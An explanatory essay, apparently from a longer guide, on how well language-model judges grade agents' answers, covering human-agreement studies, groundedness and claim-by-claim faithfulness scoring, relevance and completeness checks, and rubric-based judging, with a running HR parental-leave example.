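GPT-4 did not give users its token probabilities at the time, so G-Eval asked for each score 20 times at temperature 1 and estimated the probabilities from the share of replies that gave each number. If two replies gave a 2, twelve gave a 3 and six gave a 4, the final score would be their average, 3.2.

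On a standard set of summaries that people had rated for four qualities, G-Eval's scores using GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. The best version of ROUGE reached 0.21 and BERTScore reached 0.23. UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation, reached 0.47, while G-Eval with the older GPT-3.5 reached 0.40. Leaving out the grading steps or the probability weighting lowered GPT-4's result by less than 0.02, so most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 must have come from the stronger model. A correlation of 0.51 was a clear advance on text matching, but it is too low for the judge's rating of a single summary to replace a person's.

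### What "over 80% agreement" measured

The best-known evidence for language-model judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported in June 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

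GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour one position, one of several biases the study found. It had to choose the same answer both times for the choice to count as a win, and any other result counted as a tie. The researchers defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The results for the first question in each conversation were:

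| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons (64%) in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. Leaving out ties is reasonable for checking whether clear preferences match, but it makes an inconsistent judge look better than it is. The study also compared the judges with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-3.5 agreed with 83% of the votes when ties were excluded, but only 54% when they were included. GPT-4's agreement fell from 87% to 64% when ties were included.

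Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was far better. A team comparing two versions of the same agent will probably see agreement closer to 70% than to 85%.

The study also measured preference, which is different from correctness. Under the main prompt, the judge chooses the better answer overall, taking into account "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A person and a judge can both prefer a well-written answer and overlook the same factual error. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgement. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade a person whose first choice was right.

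Still, GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other, so a team that would accept one graduate student's opinion had little reason to reject GPT-4's on this kind of question.

### Repeated verdicts and panels

A program can combine several verdicts on the same answer by averaging numerical scores or taking the majority of pass/fail verdicts. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 2.8% of the time. Asking the same model again can correct a random slip, but its errors are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a criterion will probably misunderstand it each time.

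This is a reason to use different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes a panel of diverse models in place of a single judge. *SLR-EVAL* (2026) used a panel of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each of which judged every criterion three times. The program converts each of the nine verdicts to 1 (satisfied), −1 (contradicted) or 0 (anything else) and takes the median, so a criterion earns credit only if at least five of the nine verdicts are "satisfied".

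### Agreement on explicit criteria in 2026

SLR-Eval also provides some of the best recent evidence for judges. Agents must find flaws in 58 real design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Python, and suggest revisions. The judges compare the results with 1,726 yes/no criteria based on expert reviewers' comments on the proposals. Language models drafted the criteria, and two researchers checked each one against the original discussion, changing or removing 24% of them. Each criterion had to cover a single point, make sense by itself and specify which near misses earn no credit.

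To test the judges, two people independently labelled 28 agent responses from 14 of the tasks, for a total of 852 decisions on whether a response satisfied a criterion. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. A single judge verdict agreed with a human reviewer's about as often, 89.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.74. The full study needed more than 350,000 verdicts, which would be impractical to collect from people.

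Combining nine verdicts helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. The combined verdict agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% of decisions and with the other on 89.7%, on average about one percentage point more often than a single verdict did. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the reviewers differed from each other. But on the 763 decisions where the reviewers agreed, the combined verdict differed from them 32 times, each time denying credit that both had given.

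By the reviewers' standards, the panel therefore erred mostly by being too strict, which made its scores too low. The published figures imply that it gave credit for 77% of the criteria that the first reviewer considered satisfied and 69% of those that the second did. Its specificity, the share of unsatisfied criteria to which it gave no credit, was above 98% against both. One possible cause is that the judges were prompted to give nothing for partial coverage and never to infer what a response leaves unstated. People may apply such rules less literally. The panel did better at comparing agents. It ranked the two agents tested on each task in the same order as the first reviewer on 12 of the 14 tasks and the second on 11.

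Agreement was higher still in *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 842 office, technical and creative tasks. Each task was based on a skill, a written procedure for the agent to follow. Two experts divided the requirements into small criteria with explicit pass and fail conditions. The judge, GPT-5.5, inspected the files the agent produced and the record of its work.

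The researchers ran the judge twice on 50 tasks attempted by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 941 decisions. The judge agreed with the human verdicts on about 96% of them, with a kappa of about 0.90. The judge's two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, nearly as often as they disagreed with the human verdicts (3.4% and 3.6%).

That result applies to one judge model, and another was much stricter. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same work, and compared the share of tasks on which the agent met every completion criterion. With access to the skill, Opus 4.8 did so on 54% of tasks according to the human verdicts, 52% and 56% according to the two GPT-5.5 runs, and only 30% according to Sonnet 5.5. Both judge models ranked the three agents they graded in the same order, but a team with a release threshold of 50% would have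 approved Opus 4.8 using GPT-5.5 and rejected it using Sonnet 5.5. A team that changes its judge model needs to check the new one against human labels before comparing its scores with earlier ones.

In both studies, the judges answered narrow questions that people had written or checked in advance. For the parental-leave case, a team could decide what a good answer must contain and replace the overall verdict with five such questions, which would leave the judge less to decide. Does the answer give 16 weeks of paid leave? Does it mention the one-year condition? Does it direct the employee to the HR portal? Does it give the 30-day deadline? Is it free of requirements that are not in the policy? B fails the third and fourth questions, C fails the first and D fails the last, so the team can see what to fix in each case.

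It is hard to know how much of the high agreement comes from the criteria, because the 2026 judges are also much stronger models than the GPT-4 of 2023, and neither study had the same judge grade the same work without the criteria. Agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the list is complete. If the team leaves out the question about invented requirements, D passes on the other four, and a human reviewer using the same list would pass it too.

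### German law exams, where experts disagree

Language-model judges have a harder task when experts give the same work very different grades. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied written solutions to German law cases, where the reasoning counts as well as the result. It cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18.

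For their own test, they chose 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a language model alone. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from, and the person who had created the case also graded it, making 180 reviews in total. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and the solution to grade. It scored ten aspects, such as legal grounding and structure, for a total of up to 100 points.

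The judge's average score was almost identical to the blind reviewers' average, but its scores for individual solutions were typically about 11 points away from the reviewers' mean. Its correlation with that mean was 0.76, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60, well below the 0.90 in SkillForgeBench. The reviewers' own highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 24 points on average. METEOR, a measure of word overlap, had a correlation of about 0.72 with the reviewers' mean, nearly as high as the judge's. Nagl and colleagues think word overlap works well here because German exam solutions follow a fixed pattern and cite the same laws.

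They tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer by counting how many of the five blind reviewers it matched or beat. In the main version, the standard is the grades of the other blind reviewers. The judge gets a small allowance and passes if it matches or beats at least half of the five. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched or beat three of the five and passed, while four other judges failed.

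A second version used the case creator's grade as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini again matched or beat three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by language models. Its correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower for those solutions, at 0.64. Nagl and colleagues found that judges and people disagreed more when a solution reached its result differently from the reference solution, which may partly explain the weaker performance.

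The solutions written by language models are the relevant ones for grading agents, because all of an agent's answers are written by a language model. A judge that has been shown to work on human writing therefore still needs testing on the agent's own answers. But the samples in this study are too small to settle the question. Each blind reviewer graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions used in the test, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. There were also only five reviewers, so a different result for one of them would have turned either of the two passes into a fail.

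## Judging groundedness: whether the sources support the answer

The expected answers and detailed criteria in those studies took a lot of work to write. An HR assistant may get thousands of different questions, and nobody will write an expected answer for each one. But many such agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a model writes an answer from them. A judge can read the same passages and decide whether they support the answer. Researchers call this support groundedness or faithfulness, and call an unsupported statement a hallucination. Groundedness is one of the criteria of the general-quality grader in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

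Models add unsupported statements even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how faithfully models summarise documents. The latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. An automatic detector produced these rates, so their reliability depends on the detector's.

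### A grounded answer can be false

Suppose the company has raised its parental leave to 20 weeks but nobody has updated the HR document. Answer A, which says 16 weeks, is grounded because the document supports it, but it is wrong. Answer D's statement about managers is ungrounded even if it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is a hallucination, although it is correct.

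A groundedness grader therefore can't find mistakes in the sources. It also fails some additions that readers would welcome. Bao and colleagues call an addition "benign" if the source doesn't support it but common knowledge or logic does. In their collection of difficult summaries, 21% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a benign addition as their worst fault. A team that wants to allow such additions has to tell the judge so and accept that it will then rely partly on its own knowledge.

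### Counting the supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described what became the usual procedure. A first prompt has a model split each sentence of the answer into short statements, or claims. A second prompt contains the retrieved passages and the list of claims, and the model explains briefly whether the passages support each claim before it writes yes or no. The score is

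faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

For the parental-leave question, the results would be:

| | Supported by the HR document | Unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 weeks of paid leave; one year of service; HR portal; 30 days ahead | None | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| B | 16 weeks of paid leave; one year of service | None | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| C | One year of service; HR portal; 30 days ahead | 26 weeks of paid leave | 3/4 = 0.75 |
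| D | 16 weeks of paid leave; one year of service; HR portal; 30 days ahead | Manager must approve the dates | 4/5 = 0.80 |

B gets full marks even though it doesn't explain how to apply. The score covers only what an answer contains, so completeness has to be checked separately.

The score still has to become a pass or a fail. A pass mark of 0.75 would pass both C and D, and a long answer can score much higher with an unsupported claim in it, since one among twenty gives a score of 0.95. Requiring support for every claim would fail C and D, but a single mistake by the judge could then fail a fully supported answer. If a judge recognises a supported claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, A will pass 81% of the time, and a fully supported answer with twenty claims will pass only 36% of the time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split 4,903 summary sentences into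 claims and got an average of 4.7 per sentence. At that rate, an answer of four or five sentences would contain about twenty claims.

Es and colleagues tested their faithfulness score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022, too recent for the model's training data. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people decided which answer was more faithful to the page. The score picked the same answer as the people 95% of the time. When the model instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, the higher rating matched the human choice 72% of the time, partly because the researchers broke ties at random. Asking the model directly which answer was more faithful matched the human choice 54% of the time, close to guessing.

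This was an easy test, though. When the model answered without the page, about an event it had never read about, it probably made several unsupported claims. Graders often have to find a single unsupported claim.

### Overall verdicts and sentence-by-sentence checks

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark provides a harder comparison. Models answer requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. To choose the judges' instructions, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues tested several prompts against human labels for 402 responses (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The table gives the share of ungrounded responses that each judge passed, then the share of grounded responses that it failed.

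| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Sentence by sentence | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| Sentence by sentence, strict | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
| Strict, with a double-check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

When the prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole response, Gemini and GPT-4o passed more than nine in ten of the ungrounded responses, even though it told them to think step by step. The second prompt required the judge to label every sentence and justify each label with an excerpt from the document, which reduced false passes by 26 to 40 percentage points. The strict version added that the excerpt must fully support the sentence and that doubtful sentences count as unsupported, which reduced false passes by another 13 to 21 points. However, false fails rose,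 especially with Claude.

The best prompt also depended on the model. With a prompt called "span-level", Claude had 21% false passes and 22% false fails, a better balance than any in the table. With the same prompt, Gemini passed 79% of the ungrounded responses.

Like the five yes/no questions in the previous section, a list of checked claims shows the team what to fix, which a rating of 4 out of 5 for answer D would not.

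### Choices that change the score

The score depends on how finely the model splits the answer. In C, "26 weeks of paid parental leave" could be one claim or two, that the leave is paid and that it lasts 26 weeks. Counting it as two raises C's score from 3/4 to 4/5, although the answer is the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) makes this point about a similar score and adds that splitting can also introduce claims the text never made or drop ones it did. Recent models seem to make few such mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three others.

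Even when an answer is split into claims accurately, a claim separated from its condition can be hard to judge. Suppose the sources support "You get 16 weeks of paid leave" for employees with a year of service but not for someone who joined last month. A judge that sees the claim without its condition could reasonably mark it as supported or unsupported. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which splitting did not consistently improve results across different checkers and text lengths.

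The team also has to define "supported". Es and colleagues count a claim as supported if a reader can infer it from the passages. A looser definition counts every claim that the passages don't contradict. Under that definition, D gets 5/5, since nothing in the document rules out the manager's approval. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a grading tool, DeepEval, that applies the looser definition. Answers written with retrieved passages scored about 0.90, while answers written without passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict.

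Some sentences may not need support. The FACTS prompts exempt greetings, opinions and disclaimers. Answer E, "The company cares about families and offers many benefits," scores 0/2 if both halves count as factual claims. It scores 0/1 if the judge treats the first half as an opinion, and its score is undefined if the judge exempts the whole sentence, because no claims remain.

Finally, the judge needs the right sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three models as judges, with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good claims and their accuracy on bad claims) was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, where guessing gives 50%. Having the document made a much larger difference than the choice of model, although the models' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more and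 one of them was Claude Opus 4.8.

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages didn't give enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot in them and flagged the reply.

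The judge should see the same material that the agent used, including tool results. If an agent looked up an employee's start date in a database, the judge needs that record to check a statement about when the employee qualifies for leave. Adding other material can make the judge less accurate. In the same study, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Even a correct reference summary, placed beside a news article, removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out. A reference helped with questions that have a single answer, but for longer answers, comparing with the expected answer in a separate check seems safer.

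### How accurate the judges are

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires answers that people have labelled. *RAGTruth* (2024) provided nearly 18,000 model-written answers based on retrieved documents, in which annotators marked unsupported text at the word level. LLM-AggreFact, introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), combines RAGTruth with ten other collections. Its test set has 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human label. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by their balanced accuracy averaged over the eleven collections.

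In mid-November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three commercial models and splits claims into parts, matched that score. It accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones. They sell the system, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, one of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, did about as well alone, with 80% on both measures.

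A rate of 80% can mean many false alarms when most claims are supported. On the RAGTruth part of the test, Hobbs and Hinson's system did better than average, accepting 85% of supported claims and catching 91% of unsupported ones. But only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims were unsupported. It caught about 1,150 of these and wrongly flagged about 2,280 supported claims, so about two out of three flags were mistakes.

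Checkers' scores also differ greatly across the eleven collections. They are close to 90% on RAGTruth but about 60% on ExpertQA, where the leading systems are within two points of each other. These systems are very different, so the human labels may be part of the reason none scores much higher.

FaithBench contains only hard cases. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and experts labelled 660 of them. The best detector in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a new prompting method. GPT-4o rose from 56% in the original study to 79.5% with this method, so much of the gain came from the method rather than a newer model. The experts also struggled with these cases. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes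 no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the judges of FACTS Grounding with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The benchmark averages the verdicts of more than one judge because models tend to favour their own responses. The researchers tested the candidates on 320 responses, of which people had labelled 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published rates imply these counts:

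| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses failed (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new prompt | 22 | 69 | 72% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 49 | 18 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 35 | 42 | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 58 | 3 | 81% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the combinations tested, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. The researchers sensibly chose judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. A slight revision of the prompt more than halved GPT-5's false passes but almost quadrupled its false fails. The two chosen judges passed an average of 70% of these responses, while people passed 79%, so a groundedness score from such judges isn't a reliable measure of the actual share of grounded answers.

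*EJAI* (2026), one of two smaller studies from November 2026 that tested judges on working assistants, evaluated a system for public debate about data centers and environmental justice. Researchers working in pairs labelled whether the sources supported each of 185 claims, and they agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with 90.0% of their labels and the newer GPT-6 Astra with 85.1%. GPT-4o's higher agreement doesn't show that it is better at finding unsupported claims, because a judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of the labels. GPT-4o flagged only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%, compared with 9.5% of the human labels. The study reports both judges' results and doesn't treat either as definitive.

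*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policies, a task close to the HR example. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the groundedness of its answers from 0 to 2. They often gave the same answer different scores, and kappa, in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.40. The differences mostly cancelled out, so the averages were nearly identical, at 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for the human raters.

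### Human and model labels at TREC

The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides trained assessors. In 2024, 45 systems answered questions and cited passages for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's. The assessors and GPT-4o each read a sentence with the first passage it cited and labelled the sentence as fully, partially or not supported.

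Human assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 pairs, a kappa of about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%, often because GPT-4o rated as partly supported what the assessors rated as unsupported. On a further 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. Some of that increase may only reflect the label's influence on their choices.

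The researchers then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o in just over half of the cases and with the original assessor in about a third. Assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of passages, and had sometimes accepted unsupported statements, perhaps because they knew them to be true. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing or overlooking the end of a long sentence. At least some of the measured error of model judges therefore comes from errors in the human labels.

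The assessors and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on the ranking of the 45 systems than on individual labels. Their rank correlation was above 0.79 on a measure that compares every pair of systems, which means they put roughly nine in ten pairs in the same order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern the next year with longer questions and an open-weight judge, GPT-OSS 120B. It ranked systems much as people did, but its scores for individual questions varied more.

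Microsoft gives similar advice about the Copilot Studio analytics that rate a sample of an agent's live answers. It warns that they may misjudge a single response but expects the overall result to be accurate in most cases. The TREC results support using the overall result to compare agents. The FACTS and EJAI results call for more caution about the overall rate itself, because a strict judge and a lenient one can report very different rates for the same answers.

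### Typical errors

A judge can accept a claim based on outside knowledge rather than the source, as some of the TREC assessors may have done. To prevent this, the strict FACTS prompt forbids outside knowledge unless it is "truly trivial" and requires a supporting excerpt. The excerpt requirement is probably more useful, because a program can check that the excerpt occurs in the source. To accept answer D, the judge would have to quote a sentence about managers, which the document doesn't contain.

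Judges can also easily miss small errors in a mostly correct text. One part of LLM-AggreFact pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of these summaries are unsupported. A commercial model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of them, and Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33. The errors that only their system found were mostly details such as a wrong time or quantity, or two sides of a story swapped. In about half of these cases, the system caught the error because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

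A rule that compares the numbers in the claim and the source would catch the "26 weeks" in C. Hobbs and Hinson included such a rule, and over the whole test it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Claims can legitimately round, convert or add up the numbers in a source, so a mismatch is a better reason to recheck a claim than to reject it.

Some claims are supported only by several passages together. Suppose one document gives an employee's start date as 1 March 2026 and another contains the one-year rule. They support "You can take parental leave from March 2027" only when combined, so a judge that checks each passage separately will mark this claim as unsupported. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checked passages separately because its models could not take in all the documents at once, and TREC's assessors read only the first cited passage. Putting all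 the passages in one prompt solves this problem but may make the judge less accurate, since Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time.

Long sources are also harder to check. Some small checkers described in *Verify with Caution* (2025) can process only about 500 tokens at a time, so they split a document into pieces, which can separate a rule from its exception. Larger models can process the whole document but may still miss the relevant lines. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of about 81% with sources under 200 words and 77% with sources of 800 words or more, although the mix of collections also differed between the two groups.

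Kumar and colleagues found that when they hid the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge caught fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the judge saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, it still caught 98% of the errors it could find with the full text. This saves money, but the selection can omit a passage the judge needs. If the software picks the paragraph granting 16 weeks of leave and omits a later one that excludes temporary staff, the judge will pass an answer that promises leave to a temporary worker.

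## Judging relevance and completeness, and combining the criteria

A groundedness judge passes answer B even though the answer leaves out how to apply. It would also pass an accurate summary of the sick-leave policy in reply to a question about parental leave. Teams therefore also grade relevance, which is whether the answer addresses the question, and completeness, which is whether it contains all the information the question calls for.

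### Relevance

An answer can be relevant and wrong. Answer C gives 26 weeks of leave instead of 16, but it addresses both parts of the employee's question as directly as A does, so a relevance judge should pass it. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* requires a good grader to measure its intended dimension "and only that dimension". If the relevance judge failed C for its wrong number, the team might rewrite the agent's instructions about staying on the subject, which would not fix the number.

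Es and colleagues measured relevance by working backwards from the answer. A model reads the answer without the question and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then turns these questions and the real one into vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question q and the n generated ones:

relevance = [cos(q, q₁) + … + cos(q, qₙ)] / n

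From A or C, the model might write "How much paid parental leave do I get, and how do I request it?", which is very close to the real question. From B, it might write "How much parental leave do employees get after one year?", which matches only half of the real question. From E, it might write "What does the company offer families?", which should score lowest.

The R package described in *ragR* (2026) still includes this calculation among its four core measures. Choosing a pass mark is as difficult as for text similarity, because the score is an average of cosines. The method may also miss cases where the agent answers a similar question instead of the one asked. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), based on experts' reviews of a system that answers questions about research papers, lists this mistake as a separate type of error. If the agent explained sick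 leave instead of parental leave, the generated question could differ from the real one by a single word, and the two would probably have a high cosine similarity.

Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 questions. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be incomplete, and people chose the more relevant answer. The score agreed with people 78% of the time. ChatGPT's ratings from 0 to 10 agreed 52% of the time, and asking it directly which answer was more relevant gave agreement 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Es and colleagues count missing or redundant information against relevance, and the weaker answers in their test were incomplete rather than off the subject. The test is therefore better evidence about how well the score detects half-answers like B than about how well it detects irrelevant ones like E. *ARES* (2023), which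 trained a separate judge model for each criterion, was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate on answer relevance than their method.

A simpler approach is to give a judge the question and the answer and ask for a verdict. Copilot Studio's general-quality grader works this way. Microsoft describes its relevance criterion as whether the response stays on the subject and directly answers the question. For the HR assistant, the instruction could be: "Does the answer address what the employee asked? Ignore whether it is true or complete." A, B, C and D should then pass and E should fail. Without the second sentence, one judge might fail B for being incomplete and another might pass it. The poor results for direct verdicts in 2023 came from a much weaker model and are not a good guide to current judges.

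### Asking whether anything is missing

In the reviews behind *An Expert Schema*, all ten experts mentioned some form of incompleteness before anyone suggested errors to look for. Such omissions are much harder for language-model judges to detect than false additions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges detect omissions as well as they detect added or altered facts. They used notes of medical consultations, which AI "scribes" now often draft, and built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a judge read the consultation transcript and graded each note separately. They scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give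 50%.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a false statement gives the judge text to check, while an omission does not. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to flag any note, complete or not. In one version, this instruction raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 10% to 40% and the share of correct notes flagged from 9% to 32%.

Judging worked better when a model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checked whether the note contained each one. On a held-out set of pairs, this procedure ranked the two notes correctly 79% of the time, compared with 53% to 65% for the best of the ordinary judges. With only one note to grade, as in practice, it caught 25% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones. A single long prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check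 them caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%, so both methods missed most of the incomplete notes.

The ordinary judges in this study ran without extended reasoning, and a judge from another model family did somewhat better on single notes. The task is also harder than grading a typical HR answer, since the procedure extracted about 39 facts per consultation and the leave question needs four. But the main finding probably carries over to HR answers, because "Is anything missing?" is just as vague there, while a judge asked "Does the answer give the 30-day deadline?" knows exactly what to look for.

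The list also has to be selective. A crude version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no real note includes everything that was said.

### Lists of required facts

The TREC conference has used selective lists since 2003. Its assessors call each entry a nugget, meaning a fact that an answer either contains or doesn't. They mark a nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

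Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the whole process for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o read the relevant passages for a question and built up a list of at most 30 facts, each of up to 12 words. It then labelled each fact vital or okay, and the software kept the 20 most important. In a last step, GPT-4o read an answer and decided whether it fully, partly or not at all contained each fact. The main score gives no credit for partial matches:

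completeness = vital facts fully contained in the answer / all vital facts

The leave question has four vital facts: 16 weeks of paid leave, one year of service, the HR portal and the 30-day deadline. A and D contain all four and score 4/4. B contains the first two and scores 2/4. C scores 3/4 because it says "26 weeks" instead of 16, and E scores 0/4. D's invented sentence about the manager doesn't affect its score.

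Pradeep and colleagues tested the method on answers from 45 systems to 56 questions that human assessors had graded. For 36 of the questions, the assessors had edited a list drafted by GPT-4o, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they had written the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours. Fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as the human scores did. The rank correlation was 0.89 with the edited lists and 0.73 with the human-written ones, so about 94% and 86% of pairs of systems, respectively, were in the same order.

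The agreement was much weaker on individual questions, where the average correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the lists and the score. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate for finding faults in individual answers. When people edited the lists and GPT-4o gave only the verdicts, the correlation on individual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A team with limited time should therefore probably spend it on the lists, since it has to write each list only once but needs new verdicts every time the agent changes.

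A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the scores themselves are right. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the edited lists, it marked 27% of the facts as fully present in the answers, while the assessors marked 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than people. Upadhyay and colleagues published two sets of scores for 20 systems on the same 22 questions and the same edited facts, one with verdicts by people and one by GPT-4.1. All 20 systems scored higher with GPT-4.1. On average, the model found 34% of the vital facts in the answers and people found 25%.

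Human graders found that the best of these systems included only 39% of the vital facts. The questions were broad, such as how sport affects society, and answers were limited to 400 words. Requiring every vital fact would fail most answers to such questions, though it is reasonable for a question about a leave policy with four vital facts.

The 2025 track also measured how many of a question's subtopics an answer covered. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its facts. The best system reached 70%. The leave question has two subtopics, the amount of leave and how to apply. B covers one of them. C covers both, because its correct one-year condition is enough to cover the first. This measure would therefore not detect the wrong number in C.

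### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. The criteria can cover required facts or the agent's conduct, such as whether it refers a sensitive case to a person. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion. In SLR-Eval and SkillForgeBench, which use this method, the judge's individual verdicts matched human ones about 90% and 96% of the time, respectively.

Other rubrics have produced similar or lower agreement. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-priced judge models on two public collections of yes/no criteria. The judges matched the human labels on 76% to 79% of the criteria for students' chemistry answers and on 70% to 80% for chatbots' replies to health questions. They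 received the criteria without examples or tuning, which may partly explain the lower figures. But more expensive models from the same companies repeated many of the same mistakes, so a stronger judge won't necessarily correct them.

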